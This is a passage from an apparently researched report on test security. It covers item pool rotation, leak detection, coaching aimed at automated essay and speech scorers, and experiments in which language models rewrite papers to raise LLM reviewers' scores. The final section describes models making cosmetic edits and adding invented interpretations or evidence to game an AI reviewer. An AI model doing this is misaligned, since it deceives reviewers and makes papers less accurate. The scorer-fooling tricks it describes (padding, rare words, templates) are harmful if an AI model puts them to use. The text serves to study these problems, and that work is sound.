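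The formula explains much of this broad coverage. If the uncertainty about a person's ability follows a normal curve, exp(−entropy) is proportional to one divided by the curve's standard deviation. An item that would cut the standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.8 is then only 25% more likely to appear than an item that would not reduce it at all. Selection is therefore close to random, which spreads exposure well but largely gives up the adaptive choice of items. In a pool with many items that are far too easy or too hard for a given person, this could reduce precision more than it did on these questionnaires. The method also has no cap on exposure, and an item counts as used in the coverage figures even if it appears only once, so a programme with a fixed exposure limit would still need a separate control.

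## Rotating item pools and finding leaked items

A cap on exposure limits how many people see an item, but test takers can combine what they remember into a list. A coaching school that questions twenty clients learns much more than any one of them remembers. Test makers therefore try to replace the item pool before such a list becomes useful, and they monitor answers for signs that an item has leaked.

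### How fast a group can learn a pool

Suppose a pool has 400 items, each test uses 20, and every informant remembers the whole test. If the test uses all the items equally, each has an exposure rate of 0.05. By the formula used for Kaplan's team in the GRE case, twenty informants together know 1 − 0.95²⁰ of the pool, which is about 64%, or about 257 items. If only 100 items circulate, each has an exposure rate of 0.20, and the group knows 1 − 0.8²⁰ of them, or about 99%.

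The second list has only 99 items, but it is worth more, because the next person's test comes entirely from the 100 items in circulation. The share of that test the group already knows grows as follows:

| Informants | All 400 items in use | 100 items in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 50 | 92% | nearly 100% |

The first row is the overlap rate, which measures what one person can pass on to another. A programme that tracks only this rate will underestimate what a group can learn. Forgetting reduces what the group knows, but mostly when the test uses its pool evenly. If each of twenty informants remembers half the items, the group knows 40% of the next test with even use and 88% with uneven use.

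Even partial knowledge can raise a score a great deal. An adaptive test looks for the difficulty at which a person gets half the items right. Someone who knows a share k of the items in advance gets those right at any difficulty, and answers the others correctly with probability P. In a long test, the ability estimate settles where

k + (1 − k)P = 0.5

If every item has a discrimination of 1, nobody guesses, and the leaked items are spread evenly over all difficulties, the estimate exceeds the true ability by −ln(1 − 2k), where k is the share of items the person already knows. Knowing 5% of the items adds only 0.1 standard deviations, knowing 20% adds 0.5, and knowing 40% adds 1.6, which would lift an average person above about 95% of test takers. Someone who knows half the items or more will keep getting over half right, so the estimate climbs until the pool has no harder items left.

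In *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006) studied groups that send people to memorise items for later test takers. They found the damage could be very severe, especially when the thieves took the test soon after a pool came into use. Of the three selection methods they compared, choosing the most informative item with Sympson-Hetter control was the most vulnerable.

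The timing of a theft matters because a list of stolen items is useful only while its pool is live. If a programme uses a pool for 30 days, a theft completed on day 4 can help people for another 26 days, and one on day 25 for only five. Sympson-Hetter is probably weak against theft because it uses the pool unevenly, which leaves thieves fewer items to learn.

### When rotation protects a pool

In *Protecting the Integrity of Computerized Testing Item Pools*, Way (1998) argued that random exposure control might not be enough to keep a programme secure, and that rotating pools was more promising. In a rotating system, the programme keeps a large stock of tried items, sometimes called a vat, and uses it to build several pools with similar content and statistical properties. It then changes which pool it uses over time or from one test centre to another.

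Splitting a stock of items into pools doesn't automatically make it safer. Suppose the programme divides the 400 items into four pools of 100 and uses the items within each pool evenly. With twenty informants who remember everything, the result depends on who gets which pool:

| Arrangement | Share of the next test that the group knows |
|---|---|
| One pool of 400 | 64% |
| Four pools, with one drawn at random for each person | 64% |
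| Four pools in turn, informants and next person in the same period | 99% |
| Four pools in turn, informants and next person in different periods | 0% |

Drawing a pool at random for each person exposes test takers to as many leaked items on average as using one large pool, because each item still has a 5% chance of reaching each informant. Using the pools in turn protects scores only if the pool changes between the informants' tests and the next person's. If the pool stays the same, the next person sees more leaked items than with one large pool, because the informants have only 100 items to learn. Zhang and Chang (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, derived the conditions under which several pools expose a test taker to fewer leaked items than one pool does, assuming that the test selects items at random.

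Pools therefore have to change faster than people can collect and distribute a list of items. ETS used its first pool for the adaptive GRE for nearly a year, which gave coaching schools ample time. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Liu, Han and Li, 2019) studied a large adaptive programme that changed its pool every ten days. Even so, the share of wrong answers on some items fell sharply and later recovered. One explanation Liu, Han and Li suggest is that cheats wait until they have some of the new items, then try to take the test before the pool changes again. Switching pools at irregular, unannounced intervals would make this harder.

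Reusing an item pool after a rest is safe only if nobody has kept a list of its questions. Websites can store questions indefinitely, so resting a pool protects it less now than when knowledge passed mainly between friends. Rotating pools between places has a similar weakness, because people at every test centre can read the same website. Prometric, a testing company, concedes in *How To Build In Security And Flexibility* that rotation is vulnerable to a concerted effort.

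### Building pools that measure equally well

Rotation is fair only if it makes no difference which pool a person gets. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions*, stresses that scores and pass decisions should both be comparable across pools. A pool with few hard items, for example, would measure strong candidates less precisely than the other pools would.

Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden (2002), in *Constructing Rotating Item Pools for Constrained Adaptive Testing*, build similar pools in two stages. To make four pools, they first sort the items into sets of four that are as alike as possible. The distance between items i and j is

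|aᵢ − aⱼ| + w × |bᵢ − bⱼ|

where w is a weight that adjusts for the different scales of discrimination and difficulty. They then send each item in a set to a different pool. A mathematical program chooses the assignment that keeps the pools' total information as equal as possible at low, average and high ability, and can also balance the types of question and the word counts.

They tried the method on 2,131 items from the Law School Admission Test, using simulated 24-item adaptive tests with no other exposure control. The highest exposure rate fell from 100% when each test could draw on all the items to below 30% with four separate pools. Errors in the ability estimates rose slightly because each test could draw on fewer good items.

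Much of the fall in exposure follows from the design. An item in one of four equally used pools can reach at most about a quarter of all test takers, but it can still reach everyone who takes the test while that pool is in use. A rotating programme therefore also needs exposure control within each pool.

Separate pools also left more than 1,500 of the 2,131 items unused. To use more of them, Ariel and colleagues let the pools overlap, an idea Stocking and Swanson published in 1998. Popular items go into one or a few pools and unpopular items go into many. In one version, items with exposure rates above 50% went into a single pool and all others went into every pool. This evened out item use, but each pool then had few of the items that measure most precisely, and the errors grew somewhat. Ariel and colleagues thought a slightly longer test could make up for the larger errors.

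Overlap between pools weakens rotation, because a leaked item that belongs to every pool stays in use after the switch. The risk is smaller if the shared items are rarely used ones, which informants are least likely to have seen. *The effectiveness of using multiple item pools to increase test security* (Lim, 2011) provides some support for this arrangement. In its worst-case simulations, every test taker knew the answers to all the overexposed items. Measurement was more precise when those items appeared only in the unshared parts of the pools than when some were also in the shared part. Without leaks, using two or three pools was as precise as using one and spread item use better.

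Few programmes can avoid overlap between pools entirely. In *Defining Item Compromise*, Zara (2006), who worked for the testing company Pearson VUE, wrote that no programme had enough items to rotate its pools daily without many items in common. Zara also described a separate protection for retakes, in which the computer records the items each person has seen and excludes them from that person's later attempts. One national programme was gathering evidence that candidates used their first attempt to study the questions and tried properly only on the second. The protection works only if the programme recognises returning candidates, some of whom change details of their names or records to avoid a match.

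### Adding, cloning and retiring items

Rotation needs a steady supply of new items, and it works because test makers can put these on the same scale as the old ones. The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, does this by including unscored trial items in live tests without identifying them. According to *Examining Changes in Item Difficulty Estimates Across Years* (Gorham and Reynolds, 2005), each registered-nurse test contained 15 trial items, which the computer assigned at random. Each item needed answers from about 400 to 500 first-time test takers who had trained in the United States.

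The programme estimates each of these people's ability from the scored items, then uses those estimates to work out the new item's difficulty. The NCLEX uses the Rasch model, which is the two-parameter model with every discrimination set to 1. If 60% of people with an ability of 0 answer the new item correctly, its difficulty is −ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about −0.4. The new item can then replace a live one without changing what the scores mean, even though the two items cover different things.

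Rotation also requires that knowing one item rarely helps with another. For example, someone who has memorised the right dose in one question gains nothing on a new question about wound care.

Cloned items satisfy this condition less well. Item writers can build a template, called an item model, and software then generates many versions of a question from it, for example by changing the speeds and distances in a problem about two trains. This makes new items cheap, but a person who learns how to solve one version can solve the rest. The 2025 review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* therefore calls for exposure control on both item models and individual items. It also warns against using two versions from one model in the same test, because this biases the ability estimate.

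Building items from shared templates can greatly weaken security. Suppose 400 items come from 40 templates with ten versions each, and every test uses 20 different templates. Each item may have an exposure rate of only 5%, but each template has a rate of 50%. Someone who learned the solutions from one earlier test-taker could answer half the next test, compared with 5% if the 400 items were unrelated. Replacing the versions but keeping the templates would not help.

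Testing programmes retire items that no longer work as expected. Gorham and Reynolds describe how the NCLEX programme does this. For people whose ability is within half a unit of an item's difficulty, it compares the share who answer correctly with the share the Rasch model predicts, adjusting for the number of people. If the standardised difference reaches 4 in either direction over a six-month pool, the programme permanently removes the item. It removed 200 to 300 items a year under this rule.

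In *The Role of Security in Today's Testing Programs* (2011), Garcia and Woo of the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which owns the NCLEX, describe large item pools, frequent rotation and constant checks on item statistics. The council also pays specialists to search the internet for its questions. At that time, the NCLEX programme gave more than 280,000 exams a year.

### Why heavy use is not the same as a leak

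Exposure rates measure how many people have seen an item, but not whether any of them passed it on. Zara points out that an item can be compromised by being shown once to the wrong person, while another can be shown to hundreds of thousands of people and stay secret. Zara defines an item as compromised if its performance has changed, usually because people find it easier, and there is reason to believe that unauthorised distribution or overexposure caused the change.

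The second condition excludes changes unrelated to security. A question about HIV that was hard for nurses in 1983 would have been much easier by 2006 because nurses had learned more about it. To tell such a change from a leak, a programme needs evidence beyond the statistics, such as finding the question on a website.

NCLEX records show how weakly heavy use and difficulty can be related. Gorham and Reynolds compared the first and last difficulty estimates for 6,691 items that the exam had reused between 1994 and 2003. They counted a change if the two differed by at least two standard errors of the first estimate:

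| Change in difficulty | Share of items | Average number of times shown |
|---|---|---|
| No clear change | 58.9% | 11,757 |
| Easier | 21.7% | 24,528 |
| Harder | 19.4% | 26,974 |

If heavy use usually led to leaks, many more items should have become easier than harder, but the difference was only 157 items. The items that changed had appeared about twice as often as the stable ones, but they moved in both directions. Some of the change is statistical noise, since the last estimate has its own error. If the two errors were equal, about 16% of items would cross the threshold by chance. These averages can't rule out leaks of individual items, but they suggest that a programme would waste many good items if it retired them just because they were used often.

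Zara also distinguishes a compromised item from a compromised test. An item may have leaked without materially raising anyone's score, for example because few people who saw the leak later received the item. The Scoretop case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a leak raised scores. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* (2008) reports that the Scoretop website charged $30 a month for questions, some still in use, from the Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), an adaptive test for business schools. The test's owner won a $2.35 million copyright judgment and seized the site's records.

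Garcia and Woo report that the owner thought subscribers benefited minimally because they were "extremely unlikely" to meet the same questions in their own tests. FairTest disagreed, noting that the programme reused its pool for weeks at a time. The leak is undisputed, but its effect on scores depends on how much of the live pool the site had at any given time. The owner had an obvious interest in playing down that effect.

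### Detecting leaks from answers and response times

Adaptive testing makes leaks easier to detect because it gives each item mainly to people for whom it is about equally hard. The expected share of right answers therefore stays roughly constant, even if the ability of the test takers changes from month to month. In the two-parameter model this share is 50%. If people can also guess correctly with probability c, it is

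(1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4

which gives 68% for a question with four options and c = 0.25. Exposure control and poor early ability estimates move the share around, but a steady rise suggests a leak.

Zhang (2014), in *A Sequential Procedure for Detecting Compromised Items in the Item Pool*, repeatedly tests each item for a rise in the share of right answers. The procedure compares the share in a moving window, for example the latest 50 responses, with the share before it, and a significant increase triggers an alarm. But each new response adds another chance of a false alarm. With 100 independent tests at the usual 5% level, at least one false alarm would be almost certain. The risk is lower here because the windows overlap, but the cutoff still has to be much stricter than 5%.

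Liu and colleagues instead fit a curve to all the data for an item. On day t, they model the share of wrong answers as

π₀ × (1 − exp(−exp(α + βt)))

Here π₀ is the normal share of wrong answers before a leak, and α and β determine when and how fast it falls. The share is flat if β is zero, and the programme flags the item if β is significantly below zero. The fitted curve also gives an estimate of when the leak began.

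They tested the method on simulated 40-item tests from a pool of 400, with a 20% exposure cap, 500 test takers a day and a 30-day window. In the organised theft, twenty thieves took the test in the first four days and each remembered ten items. In the random leaks, twenty people shared ten items each at some point in the first 25 days. After a leak, the chance that a test taker knew the item rose towards 100%, and the simulations varied how fast:

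| Time until half of test takers know the item | Type of leak | Leaked items found | False alarms among sound items | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Organised | 93.7% | 4.5% | 17.5 days |
| 14 days | Random | 67.6% | 2.0% | 12.4 days |
| 1.4 days | Organised | 99.4% | 4.1% | 3.5 days |
| 1.4 days | Random | 98.8% | 4.7% | 3.0 days |
| 0.5 days | Organised | 98.9% | 4.3% | 5.0 days |
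| 0.5 days | Random | 99.7% | 4.0% | 2.6 days |

Most false alarms were for easy items. The method missed many slow, random leaks because some began only a few days before the window closed.

Slow leaks can do more harm than fast ones when harm is measured by how many test takers already know the item, although Liu and colleagues consider the long delay in detecting slow leaks fairly harmless. In the organised theft, 58% of test takers knew a slowly leaking item when the alarm came, compared with 82% for the leak with a half-time of 1.4 days, but the slow leak went on five times as long. If 100 people a day receive the item, their leak formula implies that about 580 people who already know it receive it before the alarm, compared with about 180 for the faster leak.

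Zhang's procedure did worse on the same simulated data. At the 5% level, it flagged more than 70% of the items that had not leaked in every condition. With a cutoff of 0.01%, false alarms on slow random leaks fell below 2%, but it found only 37% of the leaked items. On fast random leaks, it found over 90% of them, with false alarms of about 2% to 3%.

In all these simulations, everyone eventually knows a leaked item, which makes detection much easier. If only 5% of test takers had bought a list of leaked items, the share of right answers on an item would rise from 50% to 52.5%. A single test at the 5% level would need about 2,500 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which takes 25 days at 100 answers a day. A programme that rotates its pools every ten days would have changed them twice by then.

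Liu and colleagues also applied their method to ten days of data from the programme with the ten-day rotation. It flagged 32 of 2,905 items, while Zhang's procedure flagged more than 600. They take the low number as a sign that the programme is fairly secure. But a 5% false alarm rate would have produced about 145 flags even with no leaks, so the method was evidently more cautious on these data than in the simulations. Ten days is also too short to catch most slow leaks, and nobody knew which items had leaked. *Hybrid Threshold-Based Sequential Procedures for Detecting Compromised Items* (2021) applied sequential monitoring to the real item pool of a licensing exam and combined different cutoffs to find more leaks without raising more false alarms.

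Response times provide a second signal, because people who already know an item tend to answer it faster. In *Sequential Detection of Compromised Items Using Response Times in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Choe, Zhang and Chang (2017) monitored both the share of right answers and the average response time. In simulations with a real item pool, this method found markedly more leaked items and raised fewer false alarms than monitoring answers alone. Choe's dissertation, *Advancements in test security* (2017), reports further simulations in which a likelihood-ratio test detected leaks quickly even when few test takers knew the item. The test compares how well the data fit a model with a leak and one without. Cheats who know about the monitoring could wait before answering, but this would not hide the rise in right answers.

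Other methods look for people who knew items in advance, rather than for the leaked items themselves. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes one by McLeod that updates the probability that a person is cheating with each answer. In a 28-item test with 15 leaked items, it caught 80% of the cheaters and wrongly flagged 3% of honest people. If 5% of test takers cheat, these rates mean that about four in ten of the people it flags are honest. A flag can justify an investigation, but it is weak grounds for cancelling a score.

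A programme can also correct scores without accusing anyone, by estimating when an item leaked and dropping it from the scores of everyone who took it afterwards. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the estimated date was usually about a day off, and dropping the suspect items brought the ability estimates closer to the true values. But after an organised theft, as few as 22 of the 40 items remained. If the items are about equally informative, scoring only 22 makes the standard error about 35% larger, for honest test takers as well as cheats.

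## Coaching for automated scorers of essays and speech

Replacing a leaked question does not change how a machine scores the answers. Several large tests have used the same automated scorer for years, across hundreds of essay and speaking questions, so coaching schools have had time to work out which features of an answer raise the score. These tests are the longest-running example of applicants adapting to an automated scorer.

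### Early attempts to fool e-rater

ETS began using its essay scorer, e-rater, alongside human raters on the GRE in 2008. E-rater measures features such as grammatical errors, word length and rarity, and the number and length of paragraphs. It combines these in a sum weighted to match human scores as closely as possible. The features are only stand-ins for good writing. People with a large vocabulary tend to use rarer words, for example, but anyone can memorise a list of rare words and use them badly.

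Years before the launch, ETS researchers invited people to exploit this weakness. In *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) explained the system to students, linguistics professors and assessment specialists. They asked each person to write some essays that e-rater would score too high and others that it would score too low. Two trained raters also scored every essay on the GRE's 1-to-6 scale.

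The 27 writers produced 63 essays. E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 that they expected it to overrate, including 20 by at least one point and three by three points or more. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. E-rater also did not penalize rambling or faulty logic if the essay had complex sentences and the right words for the topic. Only 10 of 24 attempts to make e-rater underrate an essay worked.

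On these essays, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other but only about 0.4 with e-rater's. E-rater did far better on ordinary essays. *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) reports a correlation of 0.79 between e-rater and a human rater on GRE opinion essays, compared with 0.74 between two human raters. ETS had improved e-rater in the meantime, but much of the difference probably comes from what the writers were trying to do. An organisation that checks an AI scorer only on submissions from people who weren't trying to game it will therefore overestimate how well it will work later.

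Powers and colleagues (2014) report in a summary of the study that ETS responded by adding flags for repetitive essays, which now go straight to human raters.

Bejar and colleagues (2014) tested a strategy that a test taker could use on any question. They replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as if the writer had memorised a list. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) report in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that 80% to 90% of the essays kept the same score. The gains went mainly to weak essays, and strong ones more often lost a point.

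### Nonsense essays

Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the 5% limit made this test too mild because it meant changing only ten words in a 200-word essay (Perelman, 2020, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*). In 2014, he and three students had built BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into a meaningless essay of long, rare words. One BABEL essay that received the top score contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

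The program took four weeks to write, and all four scoring engines that the team could use gave its essays high scores. The team tested e-rater through a paid practice website for the GRE, where it scored essays without a human rater. On the web page *BABEL Generator*, Perelman lists the score and length of each of the 38 essays that received a score. Grouped by length, the results were:

| Length | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
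|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 700 words | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 700 to 949 words | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 950 to 998 words | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Perelman made the longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter ones, so they were no more coherent than the rest. They still scored higher, which suggests that padding alone raised scores by a point or more.

ETS repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Cahill and colleagues generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five types of writing task. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version scored many of them lower, but still far higher than a human rater would have.

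They then trained a separate program to recognise BABEL essays from the same features that e-rater uses for scoring. It classified all 41,260 essays in its test set correctly. It flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real tests, and human raters had already judged almost all of these very poor or impossible to score.

The features that produce a high score can also expose the trick, because a weighted sum has no upper limit on what counts as good. If rare words earn points, more rare words earn more points, even beyond what any real writer would use. In the ETS data, the values of the vocabulary measure for BABEL essays and real essays did not overlap. A student who adds a few memorised words stays within the normal range, gains less and is much harder to detect.

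Perelman therefore argues that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, since nobody can run BABEL in an exam room, and that it will miss the padding and word lists that coaching schools actually teach. Cahill and colleagues partly agree, saying that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to identify. They also describe a common pattern in which someone finds a trick and the developers then block it. Language models can account for meaning better than e-rater did. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) examines how well scorers based on these models resist the influence of irrelevant features.

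### Memorised text in real GRE essays

*Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) compared human and machine scores by country, using more than 750,000 essays from real test takers in 2006 and 2007. On opinion essays from China, e-rater's scores were up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human scores. ETS considered a difference of up to 0.10 acceptable for any group.

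In another ETS study, which Perelman quotes, Bridgeman and colleagues (2012) suggested coaching schools as a possible cause. Many schools in mainland China had students memorise large chunks of text. A human rater might recognise such text as slightly off topic and mark it down, while e-rater would reward its good grammar and structure. Perelman's own explanation is that e-rater misses many errors in the use of "a" and "the". Both explanations could be true, and the country averages can't distinguish between them. A later ETS study of GRE essays, which TOEFL Resources discusses in *toefl gangnam style part four*, somewhat supports the coaching explanation. Human raters gave no extra credit for memorised filler text, while e-rater may have scored it too high.

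ETS decided to use e-rater only as a check. If its score was within half a point of the human rater's, the human score was final. Otherwise a second person marked the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores. Under this rule, someone who fools e-rater gains nothing directly and may only trigger a second human reading. The rule saves less work, however, because ETS expected 41% of opinion essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human rater.

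By 2020 ETS was giving e-rater more weight. Perelman quotes its website as saying that the final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores when the two closely agreed. If "closely" still meant within half a point, fooling e-rater could add at most a quarter of a point to an essay's score.

### Templates in the PTE Academic

The Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE Academic) has depended much more heavily on automated scoring. Pearson launched this computer-based test in 2009. Universities use it for admission, and migrants to Australia can use it to meet the language requirement for permanent residency. Coaching for it became widespread, and Hughes and Clesham (2024) describe Pearson's response in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*.

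The most common way of gaming the test is to memorise a template, a prepared answer with gaps for the topic. In one task, test takers write an essay of 200 to 300 words. A typical template begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology" and provides a complete introduction with several gaps for the topic. In another task, they have 25 seconds to study a picture or chart and 40 seconds to describe it. One template mostly repeats "I can see", followed each time by a colour or a number. Some people decide in advance which colours and numbers to mention, whether or not the picture contains them. Coaches also teach templates for a third task, in which test takers listen to a lecture of up to 90 seconds and summarise it aloud.

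Pearson's scorer included a filter from the start that gave zero to answers that were off topic, too short or unintelligible. The filter caught simple templates, but later ones were better written, and a single answer built from one could look relevant even to an expert rater. The template became obvious only when someone compared many answers and found the same sentences in all of them.

Pearson's researchers checked whether each speaking template they had collected belonged to a particular question, and found the same templates in answers to many different questions. Test takers were learning a general answer and adapting it, with varying effort, to whatever question came up. If a template had belonged to one question, that would have meant the question had leaked, and Pearson could have retired it.

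Rotating questions therefore doesn't solve the problem. Like Kaplan's method for the GRE's "pattern-i.d." questions, a general template works on any question of its type, so it stays useful after Pearson replaces every question. Hughes and Clesham give an example that preparation websites offered for several English tests, not just the PTE.

Scoring every question by the same rule makes coaching easier, because a coaching school has to learn only one set of scoring criteria. Attali and colleagues showed that ETS could score more than 250 GRE essay questions with one set of weights for features unrelated to the topic, with little loss of accuracy. ETS adopted this approach because it saved the work of adjusting its scoring program, e-rater, for every new question.

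### Detecting the templates

Pearson first built a repository of known templates. For essays, a program compared large numbers of answers and extracted the passages they shared. Researchers then removed ordinary phrases such as "in conclusion" and could trace each remaining template to a preparation website or forum. People identified the speaking templates by hand.

Pearson then trained a model to give each answer a gaming score from 0 to 1, which predicts whether a human rater would call the answer gamed. Raters do so if much of the answer is memorised and the rest neither adequately addresses the question nor shows a genuine attempt to. The score is based on how closely the answer resembles known templates, how much of it is templated, how much original content it has and how coherent it is. From 2022, any answer with a gaming score above a set threshold automatically received zero.

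Before launch, Pearson compared the model's decisions with those of two human raters, who worked independently and did not see the gaming scores:

| | Written answers | Spoken answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the sample | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers on which the two raters agreed | 1,530 | 823 |
| Of these, flagged by the model but by neither rater | 16 | 0 |
| Still counted as errors after Pearson's review | 0 | 0 |

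Pearson reviewed the 16 disputed essays and decided that the model was right about all of them, because each contained a lot of text from known templates. This is plausible, since a rater who has never seen a template can't recognise it. But Pearson was evaluating its own system and reviewed only the essays that counted against the model, so the number of errors could fall but not rise. The raters' original judgement is more independent evidence, because they made it without knowing the model's decision.

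The figure of 16 in 1,530, or about 1%, also doesn't show how often a flag is wrong, which is what someone who receives a zero needs to know. It is a share of all the essays on which the raters agreed. If the model had flagged 80 of these essays, one flag in five would have been a mistake by the raters' first judgement. Hughes and Clesham don't give the number of flags. They also don't report how many gamed answers the model missed, though they say Pearson set the threshold cautiously to avoid punishing honest test takers.

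The comparison leaves out the hardest cases, the 470 essays and 177 spoken answers on which the raters disagreed. The raters agreed on 76.5% of essays, but that may not indicate a shared standard. Two raters who each flagged a random 15% of the essays would agree on about 75% of them, because both would pass most essays. The paper does not include the number of essays Pearson's raters flagged, so it is unclear how much better than chance they did.

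A repository also can't protect against templates that Pearson doesn't find. The company searches websites and social media for new templates and regularly compares large samples of answers. TOEFL Resources, a site for teachers of English tests, notes in a comment on Pearson's paper that some students pay high fees for personal templates that their tutors neither publish nor sell to anyone else. Web searches won't find these, and comparing answers won't either if only one person uses each template. Detection therefore works best against free, popular templates, and people who can afford private coaching are more likely to avoid it.

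### Adding human raters

In 2024 Pearson added human raters to mark the content of the picture descriptions and lecture summaries. For each answer, the raters see whether the model detected significant evidence of gaming, some evidence, or little to none. If the rater's content score differs from the automated one, a senior rater decides. Pearson can therefore act on borderline answers, for which an automatic zero would have been too risky. The raters' decisions also provide new training data for the model.

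Pearson field-tested the new procedure on 998 people, whose old and new speaking scores correlated at 0.95. Hughes and Clesham conclude that honest test takers will see no effect, but the correlation doesn't establish this. It would be just as high if the new procedure had lowered everyone's score by the same amount. Even if the old and new scores had the same average and spread, a correlation of 0.95 would leave a typical difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between a person's two scores, which could matter to someone close to a visa threshold.

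We can learn even less about gaming from the field test. Its raters could not see the model's evidence, so Pearson tested a different procedure from the one it introduced. The test takers may also have had less reason to use templates than people whose visas depended on their scores.

Pearson extended human marking in August 2025. *PTE changes 2025* explains that people and the automated scorer now both mark content in seven of the 22 question types, including the essay. Two of the seven, responding to a situation and summarising a group discussion, are new speaking tasks. If the two scores for an answer differ, a second person decides. Human raters and the machine use the same rating scales, which Pearson publishes.

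Only the machine marks pronunciation and fluency. Pearson presents this as protecting test takers from raters' bias over accents, but it also means that human marking gives no protection against coaching aimed at how people speak.

It is hard to tell how well these changes have worked. Hughes and Clesham call the automatic detection effective, but they give no figures for template use before and after 2022. Pearson's statement that people who give genuine answers won't notice a difference after the 2025 changes is an assurance, not a measurement. A useful test would have human raters, without knowing the dates, judge how common templates were in answers from before and after each change. Hughes and Clesham do not expect a permanent solution, because they think highly motivated test takers will eventually learn to game new question types too.

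### Repeat test takers and mistaken coaching

People who take a test several times can experiment on the scorer. Knoch, Huisman and colleagues (2020), in *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices*, interviewed 60 people who had recently retaken the PTE Academic and prepared on their own. The test takers changed their preparation in response to each result. The PTE gives separate scores for reading, listening, speaking and writing, so a test taker can see which part has improved after trying something new.

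More people improved significantly in speaking than in any other skill, and some of the methods they used for it had nothing to do with speaking better English. But we can't tell from interviews how much these methods contributed, because the same people were also practising their English and becoming familiar with the test. Some would have scored higher the second time by luck alone, because people who retake a test have often just had an unusually bad result. Knoch and colleagues, quoted by Hughes and Clesham, link the use of these methods to Australia's strict requirements for permanent residency, which encourage people to try anything they think will work, whether or not it improves their English.

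Much of the advice that test takers follow is wrong. According to Hughes and Clesham, some coaches have told people to repeat only part of a sentence when the task is to repeat all of it, on the theory that they will make fewer errors. Others advise filling every second of the recording with padding, imitating a British accent, or speaking like a robot or unnaturally fast. Hughes and Clesham attribute this advice to mistaken beliefs about how the scorer works. Pearson has an interest in discouraging such tricks, and Hughes and Clesham do not report how the tricks affect scores. They do say that even the template of colours and numbers does not produce high-scoring answers.

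Mistaken coaching still makes scores less accurate. An honest test taker who could have repeated the whole sentence but follows advice to stop halfway appears less proficient than they are, and may be turned down by a university they were good enough to enter.

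## How much rewriting raises the scores given by language models

Applicants once needed a coaching school, or several attempts at a test, to learn what an automated scorer rewards. Now they can ask a chatbot to rewrite a submission, and the chatbot may run on the same model that will score it. Researchers have measured how much this helps, mainly with résumés and scientific papers. They can use papers because some conferences publish submissions with their human reviews.

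In most of these experiments, a language model scores a submission before and after a model rewrites it. A higher second score does not by itself prove gaming. Language models often give the same text different scores on different occasions, so the score might have risen without the rewrite. The rewrite may also have made the submission better.

### A single rewrite

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) drew 60 papers at random from the submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. They had a language model review each paper and score it from 1 to 10. They then gave the paper and its review to another model, with instructions to revise the paper for a higher score. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the rewrites, which cost about $0.25 per paper.

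The experiment had 24 conditions, which combined four versions of the instructions, two rewriting models (OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5). Rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every condition. The scores Claude gave also rose, but generally by less than those given by the OpenAI models, which were reviewing rewrites from their own model family.

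On this scale, 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it, so a gain of 0.45 points matters mainly for papers near the threshold. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the conference accepts the top quarter. If one author rewrites a typical paper and nobody else does, its chance of acceptance rises from 25% to 41%. If all the other authors rewrite their papers and gain the same amount, the chance for a paper that isn't rewritten falls to 13%. Authors therefore have a reason to rewrite even if they doubt that it improves the paper.

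Baumann and colleagues call the practice "paper laundering" and describe the edits as cosmetic. Their word counts show that the rewrites used more hedging and emphasis. But the model also had instructions to fix every weakness listed in the review and add missing content, so the edits went beyond wording. Baumann and colleagues say the more substantive additions were mostly invented, such as interpretations the experiments did not support. These additions are a different concern from polished prose because they make the paper less accurate.

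### Scores that change without any editing

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, measured how often scores rise when nobody edits the paper. They used 984 papers from 2024 and 2025 submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main computational linguistics conferences. About a third had been rejected. Qwen3.6-35B, a model that anyone can download, rated each paper from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

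Each paper went through ten rounds. In every round the model reviewed the current version and proposed an edit, and a further check by the same model blocked edits of a type that the experiment did not allow. Hatzel and colleagues compared the first score with the score after the tenth round. They also had the model score the unedited papers ten times:

| Instructions to the editing model | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell |
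|---|---|---|---|
| No editing, only rescoring | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Prompt modelled on Baumann and colleagues' | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any change, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |
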